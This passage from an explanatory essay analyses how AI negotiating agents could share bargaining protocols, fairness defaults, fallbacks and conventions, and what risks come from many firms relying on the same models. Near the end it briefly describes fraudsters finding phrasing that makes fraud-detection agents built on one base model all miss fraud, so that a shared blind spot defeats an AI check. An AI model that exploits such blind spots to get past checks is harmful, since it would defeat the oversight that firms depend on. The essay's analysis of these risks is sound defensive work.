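Each model designed and proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted on the proposals, and they played under the winner. A mediator published its full plan in advance and acted only for players who delegated to it, so it could cooperate on their behalf if everyone delegated and protect them if someone did not. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators did well because they are easy to understand, while a long reputation record may be clutter. He warns that the ranking is specific to these implementations.

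The scores come from four social dilemmas, not from bargaining problems. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the long-record form of reputation can each sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, although repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round. In the $100 example, these outcomes include every split that gives both A and B something, so the theorem doesn't select one.

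Contracts produced the highest total score but also allowed a very uneven split. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. A score above 1 is more than a player gets when everyone cooperates, and in these games one player can only get that much if another gets less. Claude's average is imprecise, but the researchers also observed that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

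Contracts were also harder to write when the players had different roles. In the public goods game, where all players have the same role, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other choice, whatever the others did. In the trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return, Claude's contracts succeeded in 83% of cases and the other models' in 50–67%. One game is weak evidence, but the parties in most negotiations also have different roles.

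The selection results suggest that competition can reward cooperative models under the right rules, which is encouraging for common protocols. But selection can also reduce diversity. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, three of the six models died out, so the concentration index H rose from 0.17 to at least 0.33 even as cooperation increased.

### Mediating the choice of agent

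CoopEval's mechanisms apply once the agents meet. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that a mediator should step in earlier, when the principals choose which agents to send. They reason that an agent's value depends on what the other side deploys, so both principals can choose sensibly and still end up worse off.

One example concerns message formats. Player 1 has a powerful language model and prefers free text, while Player 2 has a cheaper one and prefers a structured format. If both use free text, Player 1 gets 5 and Player 2 gets 3. If both use the structured format, those payoffs are swapped. If they choose different formats, the agents can't communicate properly and each player loses 2.

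Either common format gives a total of 8. Without a shared expectation, the players may end up in an equilibrium where each randomizes, picking its own favorite format with probability 7/12. They then mismatch slightly more than half the time, and the expected total falls to 11/6, or about 1.83.

A mediator can prevent this by promising bonuses. It offers Player 1 a bonus of 8 if Player 1 uses free text and Player 2 does not, and it offers Player 2 the same bonus in the reverse case. Free text is now the better choice for each player whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays. But by making free text the standard, the mediator has also settled a small bargaining problem in favor of Player 1, who gets 5 while Player 2 gets 3. A public coin toss between the formats would give each player 4 on average.

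Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply the idea to data from GLEE, a benchmark of economic games between language models. The data cover 13 older models in alternating-offer bargaining under dozens of market conditions. For each pair of models, the benchmark gives each side's average payoff. The researchers treat these averages as the payoffs of a game in which two principals each pick a model.

If the principals choose their models freely, the only equilibrium pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a combined payoff of about 0.073. A platform that allowed only Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash would raise the combined payoff by about 11%. A platform that left every model available but recommended particular pairs and gave vouchers to principals who followed the recommendation would raise it by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original combined payoff.

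These gains are calculated from a payoff table, and nobody has yet run such a platform. The Gemini result also depends on excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stays available, there is a second equilibrium in which both sides choose it, and the total payoff is then lower than with no restriction. Limiting everyone to one developer's models also moves the market toward monoculture. The voucher scheme is easier to combine with diversity because the platform could recommend models from several developers, though this might lower the payoff.

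### Why private information still blocks deals

Two agents that share a procedure and an idea of fairness can still miss a good deal, because neither knows what the deal is worth to the other. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no protocol can fully remove this problem.

Their theorem concerns a buyer who privately knows what an item is worth to them and a seller who privately knows what it costs them. The value and the cost are independent draws from continuous ranges that overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

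- Trade happens whenever the value exceeds the cost, and only then.
- Neither side gains by misreporting its value or cost.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

A simple case shows the size of the loss. Let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer submits a bid and the seller an asking price at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two, and otherwise they don't trade.

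The buyer has a reason to bid less than v. Suppose the seller's asking prices are spread evenly from 1/4 upward. Raising the bid b slightly wins a few more trades, each worth v − b to the buyer. It also raises the price by half the increase in every trade the buyer would have won anyway, a cost proportional to (b − 1/4)/2. The best bid balances the two:

v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, so b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The same reasoning for the seller gives an asking price of 2c/3 + 1/4. These two formulas are best replies to each other and form what economists call the linear equilibrium. Trade requires 2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to v − c ≥ 1/4, so deals worth less than 1/4 in total don't happen.

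If every worthwhile trade went through, the average gain would be 1/6, or 32/192. Missed trades reduce this by 5/192, to 27/192, so the procedure captures 27/32 of the possible gains, about 84%. It misses a larger share of the deals themselves, 7 in 16 of those that could have benefited both sides, because the missed deals are the ones with the smallest gains.

On a scale from $0 to $100, a buyer with a value of $60 bids $48.33, and a seller with a cost of $40 asks for $51.67. They don't trade, although a deal would have created $20 in gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in this uniform case no other procedure that satisfies the last three conditions captures more than 27/32 of the possible gains on average.

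Cognizant's halfway-price arbiter works much like this game. If both agents report honestly, every worthwhile deal goes through. But consider a buyer who values an item at $70 and faces an honest seller whose cost is $40. The buyer pays $55 if it reports honestly, but only $47.50 if it reports a value of $55. Developers could train agents to report honestly, but each principal would then have a reason to switch to a less honest agent.

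Some features of a market can reduce the loss. A contract net that reaches many suppliers leaves each of them less room to overstate its costs, because a competitor may win the job. Audited cost data would help too, by making private information public. But even if both agents strictly follow a common rule for splitting the gain, neither learns from it how large the gain really is.

### A flaw that reaches every user

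As a protocol spreads, more people depend on its details. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon support Agent2Agent on their cloud platforms, and that Huawei uses it to connect the assistant in its operating system with other apps. The foundation, which took over the protocol on August 17, 2026, argues that neutral governance protects users from the decisions of a single vendor, but such governance does not protect them from a mistake in the standard.

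Ghumare points out that a standard request in Agent2Agent does not return until the task has ended or needs input, unless the developer changes a setting. This is harmless when the answer takes five seconds, but in a long negotiation an agent that waits for a reply could miss the deadline. Developers who overlook the setting will build agents with the same fault, whichever models they use.

Security rules carry the same risk. An agent can register a web address where another agent sends it updates on a task. The specification advises agents to refuse addresses inside private networks, because an attacker could otherwise use this function to send requests into someone else's internal systems. Without that advice, developers who followed the specification exactly could all have shipped the same vulnerability.

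A bargaining protocol would also create new ways to exploit agents. If its rule for matching acceptances to offers had a loophole, a supplier who found it could hold buyers to prices they never accepted, whether their agents ran on Claude, GPT or Gemini. The concentration index H would not reflect this risk, because it takes only models into account.

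## Agreeing in advance on how to split the gains

Even with a flawless protocol, the agents for A and B could clash over how to split the $100. A default bargaining solution prevents this. If both developers build in the Nash split, each agent can expect the other to accept $50 but no less, so A's agent gains nothing by holding out for $60, nor B's agent by holding out for $66.67. The agents can still depart from the default when both prefer another deal, such as a lower price in exchange for later delivery.

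When developers had to guess what the other side would build, A's side averaged 33.33 units and B's side averaged 20. The Nash default gives them 50 and 25, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky default gives them 37.50 and 31.25. An egalitarian default helps only B and a utilitarian default helps only A, but neither leaves either side worse off than guessing did.

The two sides still want different defaults. A prefers the utilitarian rule, then Nash, then Kalai-Smorodinsky, then the egalitarian rule, and B's order is the reverse. Choosing a default is therefore also a bargaining problem, and two industry groups that each promote their own favorite could end up with no common default.

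The choice is easier for firms that don't know which position they will be in. A firm that expects to be in A's and B's positions equally often would average 40 units under the utilitarian rule, 37.5 under Nash, 34.4 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 33.3 under the egalitarian rule, so it would choose the utilitarian default. This reasoning is essentially the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. But insurers and claimants, or employers and job seekers, seldom trade places.

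### What each rule gives up

All four rules are impartial, and none wastes anything either side could use. They differ in three other properties. The table of these properties follows one in an overview by Stastny and colleagues, except in one cell.

| Property | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The units of utility don't matter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
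| Options that nobody chose don't matter | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody loses when the options improve | No | In part | Yes | No |

Utility has no natural unit, so B's developer could record one unit per dollar instead of half a unit without changing anything about B. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky splits would stay the same in dollars. Under the egalitarian rule, A's share would rise from $33.33 to $50. Under the utilitarian rule, every split that gives A $60 or less would have the same total utility. If B's developer recorded slightly more than one unit per dollar, the utilitarian rule would give B all $100.

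*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) traces this difference to two views of utility. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules treat utility numbers as having no concrete meaning, while the egalitarian and utilitarian rules treat them as real amounts, such as willingness to pay. Agents could get a common unit by stating their gains in dollars, but a dollar would then count the same for a struggling supplier as for a large corporation, which many people would not call fair.

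The second property, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the chosen option still be chosen if some of the other options disappear. If A could use all $100, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would give it $50. When A's limit of $60 is restored, the $50 split is still available and the Nash rule still selects it, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule cuts A's share to $37.50. Someone could defend the cut by saying that A had a stronger claim when it could use more.

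The third property is monotonicity. Suppose that with exactly $60, B can now buy a machine that makes the money worth 45 units instead of 30, and no other option changes. Giving A $40 and B $60 now yields a Nash product of 40 × 45 = 1,800, compared with 1,250 at the old split, so A's share under the Nash rule falls from $50 to $40. The utilitarian rule also selects the new option, and A's share falls from $60 to $40. A loses under both rules even though no option got worse for either agent. If the agents can use a lottery between options, A's utility rises from 37.5 to 45.6 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and from 33.3 to 42.2 under the egalitarian rule, and B gains as well.

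Stastny and colleagues list Kalai-Smorodinsky as fully monotonic, but it has only a weaker version of the property. When A's limit rises from $60 to $100, only A's options improve, yet B's share falls from $62.50 to $50, while the egalitarian split stays the same.

No rule can have all the attractive properties. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that only one rule satisfies their four axioms, and it is not Nash's. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that the two rules conflict because, among the standard rules, only Nash's is independent and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is monotonic.

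Each rule also tends to favor a certain kind of party. The utilitarian rule favors whoever gets the most out of an extra dollar, and the egalitarian rule favors whoever gets the least out of it. Kalai-Smorodinsky favors the side with the most to gain. The Nash rule favors the side that is less afraid of risk. Suppose two parties split $100, and one values money linearly while the other's utility is the square root of its dollars. The Nash rule gives the second, more cautious party only $33.33. Small suppliers that cannot afford to lose a contract are likely to be the cautious party.

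### How a known default invites false reports

Once everyone knows the rule, each principal can work out which false statement would increase its share. B might invent another offer worth 10 units. A might claim that it can use all $100. The table gives A's share in each case.

| Default | Both honest | B invents an offer worth 10 units | A claims it can use all $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $50.00 | $40.00 | $50.00 |
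| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $37.50 | $34.29 | $50.00 |
| Egalitarian | $33.33 | $26.67 | $33.33 |
| Utilitarian | $60.00 | $60.00 | $100.00 |

Under the Nash default, every unit that B adds to its invented offer moves another dollar from A to B. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is less sensitive to that lie but more sensitive to A's, because its result depends on options that nobody chooses. Under the utilitarian rule, B's invented offer has no effect as long as it is worth no more than 20 units. A's lie doesn't help A under that rule, since A has no use for the last $40, but it leaves B with nothing.

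Rules that depend on units of utility also allow an agent to lie about how much a dollar is worth to it. Under the egalitarian default, B would understate this value, claiming that a dollar is worth only a quarter of a unit, which cuts A's share to $20. Under the utilitarian default, B would overstate it, claiming that a dollar is worth slightly more than one unit.

If both sides exaggerate, the impasse can return. Suppose A invents another offer worth 50 units and B invents one worth 30. A now appears to need at least $50 and B at least $60, so an arbiter that believes them would conclude that no deal is possible.

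If the rule ignored what each side could get elsewhere, neither side would have a reason to invent outside offers. But theorists generally think a rule should respond to real alternatives. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, proposes a rule under which a side's payoff rises, "in agreement with intuition", when its disagreement point (what it gets if there is no deal) improves. Ignoring real alternatives would also block good deals. If B really had an offer worth 30 units, it would refuse a fixed split of $50 each, even though any split that gave B between $60 and $100 would suit both sides.

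Evidence can help in some cases. A rival supplier could sign its offer, and B's agent could show the signature to an arbiter. A firm's usable maximum depends on its plans and capacity, which outsiders can rarely check. As Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies, no default can remove the problem entirely when each side's values are private. (A default that all sellers know could also help them coordinate their prices.)

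### Agents that accept several rules

Developers may not need to agree on one rule. Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. They modified their tit-for-tat learners by giving each a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. An agent starts with one function from its list and picks again if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes the partner only if the partner's behavior looks like real defection.

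In the tests, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists of acceptable splits had nothing in common. Suppose A's agent accepts the utilitarian and Nash splits, and B's agent accepts the Nash and egalitarian splits. They can settle on the Nash split of $50, even though each would have preferred a different one.

However, a rigid partner can exploit a flexible one. Stastny and colleagues point out that an agent that accepts either of their welfare functions will follow the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts only that one. In the $100 example, suppose that two flexible agents settle on the Nash split, while a rigid agent insists on its own side's favorite rule. The utilities are then as follows, with A's first.

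| | B flexible | B rigid |
|---|---|---|
| A flexible | 50 and 25 | 33.33 and 33.33 |
| A rigid | 60 and 20 | 0 and 0 |

As in the demand game, the better choice depends on the opponent, and the two sides can settle into a mix where about 29% of A's side and 23% of B's side build rigid agents. Two rigid agents then meet in about 7% of negotiations, compared with 18% when each agent could follow only one rule. A's side averages about 46 units and B's about 24. Flexible agents therefore recover most of what a Nash default would provide without anyone having to set a standard, but some negotiations still end in an impasse.

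Current language models are flexible in a less orderly way. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that GPT-4o agents could match the surplus people achieved, but they tended to concede to win acceptance, whereas people cared more about a fair exchange. Rigid opponents could probably exploit that tendency.

The models' idea of fairness also depends on how someone asks. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four 2024-generation models to divide goods among people, 100 times per problem. People in an earlier study had often chosen the most equal outcome. The models rarely did so unless that outcome also met another criterion, usually that nobody would prefer someone else's share. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal allocation when given a menu of finished ones. Telling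 the models to care about a particular kind of fairness didn't reliably make them follow it.

These models were dividing goods for others, so the results may not carry over to bargaining, and newer models may be more consistent. The results still suggest that a developer who wants an agent to accept the Nash split and reject the utilitarian one should not rely on a sentence in the prompt. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) concludes from earlier research that training alone cannot reliably make a system comply with a norm, and that a separate mechanism should enforce the norm while the system runs.

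A norm-adaptive agent also has to tell honest disagreement from cheating, and a mistake can be harmful when its partner retaliates. In repeated cooperation games, Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated but in only 4.5% after a defection. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. If such a model mistook an egalitarian offer for a defection, the two agents might not resume cooperating.

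### Fallbacks that leave neither side worse off

Another approach changes what happens when the agents clash, without changing their ideas of fairness. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents play so that every side does at least as well as it would have under the original strategies, whatever those were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for principals who send representatives to play on their behalf. The principals jointly tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently. They don't need to predict how the representatives will play.

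Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which each player dares or swerves. If both players expect to win, neither will accept a compromise. Even a player who expects to lose has reason to claim otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore have the players make the same choices in a symbolic game and commit in advance to what each result will mean.

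| Result | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

If both players dare in the symbolic game, they commit to a lottery in which they actually collide with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. The other improvements use a move that gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing, and that Player 2 would never make voluntarily. If Player 1 wins the symbolic game, Player 2 makes that move and Player 1 transfers 3 to Player 2.

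Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players rank all outcomes and gambles as before, so they should play the new game as they would have played the old one. No result is worse for anyone and most are better, so both can accept the change even if they disagree about who will win.

This method cannot help A and B when they choose between the claims in the $100 example. Two of the possible results, 60 and 20 units or 33.33 units each, are already efficient, so a safe improvement cannot change them. If a straight-line rescaling keeps two different payoffs the same, it keeps every payoff the same, including the zeros for an impasse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find more opportunities for safe improvements when players can transfer utility to each other or sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the symbolic result.

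*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a different construction, in which the agents change only what they do after bargaining fails. Each agent has its usual strategy and a set of outcomes it would accept if the strategies clash. If they do clash and the two sets overlap, the agents move to an efficient outcome in the overlap. This account is based on *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), which calls the procedure renegotiation.

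Renegotiation guarantees each side at least what it would get from the efficient deal it likes least. In the account's main example, two countries can divide territory worth 100 units or fight a war in which each loses 50. The worst efficient deal for either country is to get none of the territory, so renegotiation guarantees each country at least zero instead of a loss of 50.

For A and B, the guarantee is much smaller. A's worst efficient deal gives it nothing, while B's gives it $40, because A has no use for more than $60. If their claims clash, B can have that $40, but the other $60 is still lost. These safe improvements are most valuable where failure is destructive, as in a lawsuit or a price war, and less valuable where the agents merely walk away.

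Even this modest fallback could change how the agents bargain. With $40 guaranteed after a clash, B's agent would risk nothing by always claiming $66.67, and A's agent would do best to give in. A should therefore accept the fallback only if it can verify that B's agent bargains exactly as it would have without the fallback.

For that reason, the guarantee requires that each agent can trust the other's commitments, for instance by reading its source code. It also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, commit independently, and don't expect the other side to punish them for offering to renegotiate. Commercial language models don't meet the first condition. Developers usually keep the weights and prompts private, and even with the weights, nobody can reliably work out a model's bargaining strategy. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies an easier case, in which others can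 check only afterwards whether a party kept its commitment. More transparency also carries a risk, because it makes aggressive commitments more believable.

Another difficulty is that the symbolic version assumes players treat two games alike if they differ only in their labels and payoff scale. Language models may not do this. In the Battle of the Sexes experiment, models may have coordinated on the opera simply because it was listed first. If the order of options can decide the result, models may not make the same choices in a symbolic game as in the original, and the improvement is no longer certain.

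### Conventions without a standard-setter

A common rule can also arise from experience. In 1993, the economist H. Peyton Young published a model in which members of two groups, such as landlords and tenants, repeatedly meet to divide a pot. Each player looks at a random sample of recent deals and makes the claim that would have done best against them. Occasionally someone makes a different claim by mistake or as an experiment. Eventually one split becomes customary, because players see the other side claiming its usual share in the deals they sample.

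Stray claims can still overturn a custom, and some customs are easier to overturn than others. Suppose the custom gives A's side $55 and B's side $45. If someone on A's side claims $56, a member of B's side can give up $1, or hold firm and risk losing $45. Giving way is better once more than 1 in 45 of the deals in the sample show the higher claim. If someone on B's side claims $46, a member of A's side does better to give way once more than 1 in 55 deals show that claim. A's side therefore gives way sooner, so the custom tends to drift toward $50, where the two thresholds are equal.

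Young proved that when mistakes are rare, the custom is close to the Nash split most of the time. This result doesn't depend on how either side measures utility, because only the proportion that a player gives up counts. But the side that looks up more past deals gets a larger share, because a few odd claims carry less weight in a larger sample. If everyone on B's side looks up twice as many deals as everyone on A's side, the custom settles near $33.33 for A. Among AI agents, a convention could therefore favor large firms and platforms with better records of past deals.

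Groups of language models can form conventions too. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that agents reached a consensus through repeated interaction, and that the group could develop a bias toward one convention even when its members showed no bias individually. A convention can spread even if no developer chose it.

Models can also coordinate without any history. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the same item from a list as an unseen partner. On a set of questions first used in Amsterdam, Llama models scored 2.24, Qwen models 1.92 and people 1.85, compared with about 1 for random choice. Pairing models from the same family improved the scores, but more step-by-step reasoning did not. A mixed population may therefore lose some of this tacit agreement and need a written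 default more than a population from a single family would.

In a game closer to bargaining, two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Aharon and colleagues matched models against recorded human choices. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, behaved much like a program that gives each disk to the nearest player. The model averaged 28.5 points, compared with 32.0 for the people. When prompted to maximize its own payoff, it averaged slightly less, at 27.3.

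Both players can use distance on a board as a cue, but the $100 problem has no equally obvious one. Models often split things evenly, as the resource-sharing experiment showed, and an even split happens to match the Nash solution here. But splitting evenly out of habit ignores each side's alternatives, and not all models do it. When one player proposes a split that the other can only accept or reject, Affonso found that Anthropic's models offer 40–50% of the money and OpenAI's newest models offer less. The evidence so far shows that models share some conventions for simple choices, but not that they share one for unequal bargains.

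### Whose idea of fairness

Critics can object that a default entrenches its designers' idea of what is fair. Letting the parties opt out is a weak answer, because both have to consent. If the default gives A $50, A has no reason to accept the $37.50 that B thinks is fairer. The designers also can't claim to be applying a consensus, since, as Hosseini and Khanna note, no principle of fairness is universally accepted.

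Even without a written default, the market would favor some parties over others. In the supply-chain experiment, the more patient side got more, and in Young's model, the better-informed side does. In the opera game, whoever came first benefited. People can at least read a written rule, work out whom it favors and campaign to change it, whereas a habit that emerges among agents may go unnoticed.

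Keeping the rule in an arbiter's code and out of the models' training can limit the entrenchment. A marketplace could then replace the Nash split with the Kalai-Smorodinsky split in one update, and different markets could use different rules. Buyers and sellers should both have a say in which rule is used, and a fixed expiry date would force them to choose again. Without an expiry date, whoever benefits from the current rule could block any change, just as A can block a split that is better for B.

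The objection is stronger where agents can already adapt to each other. All four defaults leave both sides at least as well off as they would be in a market of agents that each follow a single rule, but only the Nash default leaves both at least as well off as in the market of flexible and rigid agents. A regulator could no longer say that everyone gains from imposing Kalai-Smorodinsky, which would cut A's average from about 46 units to 37.5, or the utilitarian rule, which would cut B's from about 24 to 20.

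## How shared models turn one error into many

Agents that run on the same model tend to share conventions, but they also share mistakes. If a model misreads an unusual delivery clause for one firm, it will probably misread it for every other firm that uses the model.

### What concentration does to the size of failures

Suppose one new situation, such as an unfamiliar contract clause, arises in a market each day, and each model has a probability f of mishandling it. When a model fails, all its copies fail, so the share of the market that fails that day is the combined market share of the failing models.

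Each model adds its market share times f to the average failed share. Since the market shares add up to 1, the average is f whatever the mix of models.

The variance, which measures how far the failed share swings around its average, does depend on the mix. A model with market share s contributes s²f(1 − f), and the squared shares add up to the concentration index H. Pairs of different models contribute too if they tend to fail together. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' failures, the pairs add (1 − H)ρf(1 − f), because the products of different models' shares add up to 1 − H. The total is

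variance = f(1 − f)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

The table shows the results for f = 1%. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Models in the market | H | ρ | Average failed share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | – | 1% | 9.9% |
| Five equal, independent | 0.2 | 0 | 1% | 4.4% |
| Five independent, one with 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 1% | 6.3% |
| Five equal, correlated | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1% | 7.7% |
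| Countless tiny ones, correlated | 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 7.0% |

A correlation of 0.5 means that when one model fails, any other has about a 50% chance of failing too. At that level, replacing five models with countless models that each have a tiny market share only lowers the standard deviation from 7.7% to 7.0%. Halving the correlation among the five would lower it to 6.3%. Once a market has a few models, making them less alike helps more than adding others that are just as similar.

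With a single model, the whole market fails on one day in 100. With five equal and independent models, something fails on 4.9% of days, but the failure nearly always affects only a fifth of the market. Two or more models fail together on about one day in 1,000. Diversity therefore leaves the average loss unchanged but makes large failures rarer and small ones more common.

This exchange is only worth making if large failures do disproportionate damage. Suppose that human staff can redo up to a quarter of the market's deals in a day. A single model would overwhelm them on 1% of days, and five independent models on 0.1%. But if the staff could redo only 15% of the deals, the failure of any one of the five models would overwhelm them. They would then fall behind more often than with a single model, on 4.9% of days, though the backlogs would be smaller.

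The average stays at 1% only if all the models are equally reliable. If the best model fails 1% of the time and the other four fail 2% of the time, giving each a fifth of the market raises the average failed share to 1.8%.

### The same fault in every negotiation

Suppose a contract for pumps says that payment is due 30 days after "acceptance", which could mean acceptance of the offer or of the delivered pumps. If a model always interprets it as acceptance of the offer, buyers who use that model may have to pay for pumps that haven't arrived. A single buyer would have a dispute with its supplier, but if every buyer's agent interprets the clause this way, many firms could run short of cash in the same month.

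If agents walk away for the same reasons, trade could also stop in many places at once. Suppose most sellers used a model that tends to break off talks with rigid buyers, as DeepSeek-v3.2 did in the haggling benchmark. If an update then made a popular buying agent more rigid, deals would start to fail across the market on the same day. Probably not all of them would fail, because copies of a model see different prompts and choose their words partly at random. The single-model figure of 9.9% is therefore an upper limit.

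Others can exploit an agent that makes concessions in a predictable way. For example, a seller's agent might always propose the midpoint between the two latest offers. If it asks $60 per pump, a buyer who opens at $40 pays $50, and a buyer who opens at $20 pays $40. On an order of 500 pumps, the lower opening saves $5,000, and the buyer can use the same tactic with every seller that uses the model.

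When attackers deliberately look for weaknesses to exploit, f is no longer fixed. Suppose such a weakness costs $1 million to find and would be worth $3 million if every seller had it. The search is profitable if one model serves the whole market, but not if the model serves a fifth of it, because the weakness is then worth only $600,000. Diversity can therefore reduce the average loss as well as the large events when attackers weigh costs and benefits.

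Shared models can also disable the safeguards that should catch a mistake. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank with five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement makes the system more confident that the transactions are legitimate. A firm that uses one agent to negotiate contracts and another to check them has the same problem if both share a base model. If each agent misses 1% of bad clauses and their errors are independent, one bad clause in 10,000 gets past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about one in 200 does, and if their errors are identical, one in 100 does.

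### How a better shared model can leave everyone worse off

The variance formula treats each negotiation as separate. When firms compete for the same partners, using the same model can also lower the average result, even if nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this in a model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

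The model also applies to two buyers who each need a supplier. Suppose three suppliers are worth $1,000, $500 and nothing to either buyer, and each can serve only one buyer. Each pair of suppliers in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 when a buyer uses its own advice, and by 2.2 when it uses the shared model. A buyer's own advice puts the best supplier first 57% of the time, and the shared model does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value each buyer gets, with buyer A's listed first.

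| | B uses its own advice | B uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own advice | $621 and $621 | $614 and $641 |
| A uses the shared model | $641 and $614 | $619 and $619 |

Whatever the other buyer does, each gains by using the shared model. But when both use it, each gets $619 instead of $621.

The buyer who chooses second bears the loss. If both buyers use the same ranking, the second has to take the shared model's second choice, without any new information. Separate rankings give two independent assessments of the suppliers. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare using separate rankings to a hiring committee that fills one post, then meets again the next day to rank the remaining candidates from scratch.

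Their proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose competitor uses it is indifferent between using it too and using its own evaluator. If the competitor went back to its own evaluator, the firm would do better, because a less accurate competitor more often leaves a good candidate available. Both firms would therefore be better off with their own evaluators. That remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, although both firms would then strictly prefer to use it.

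The theorem requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second choice. And a firm that hires second must do better, on average, when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold for the kind of ranking in the supplier example. They can fail for other kinds, and Kleinberg and Raghavan describe one kind for which sharing makes no difference and another for which a firm can do better by sharing.

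The losses are also small in most of their examples. In one, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence. If each wrongly ordered pair in a ranking made the shared model three times less likely to produce that ranking, both buyers in the supplier example would get $654.

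In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the damage. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) For any number of firms and sources of advice, if firms choose their sources freely and none could gain by switching, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would produce. Under that best choice, the firms would hire a certain set of candidates. If other firms have already hired candidates who make up at least half of that set's value, the total is already at least half of the best possible. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could obtain at least that much by switching sources. Since no firm gains by switching, their current hires must be worth at least as much.

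A guarantee of half still allows a serious loss. It also requires every source to be at least as likely to rank two candidates correctly as incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that there is no limit on the damage if sources can violate this condition without restriction. A supplier would cause such a violation by finding a phrase that puts it at the top of every buyer's list. The guarantee is therefore weakest against deliberate exploitation, which is the most worrying risk of shared models.

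### Matching and differing in an experiment with 16 models

Language models can avoid clashing over the same supplier only if they can choose differently from one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 16 models from seven developers and 301 people in the United States. The participants answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a color or a car manufacturer.

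The experiment had three versions. In the first, participants could give any valid answer. In the second, they earned a reward only if their answer matched an unseen partner's, and in the third, only if it differed. Each model answered every question 50 times in each version, which produced 28,800 answers. Each person took part in one version and could earn a $1 bonus. People's partners were other people, and models' partners were other models. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

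| Partners | Any answer will do | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Both models and people responded to the reward. But the models were much better than people at matching and worse at differing, even when the two partners ran on different models.

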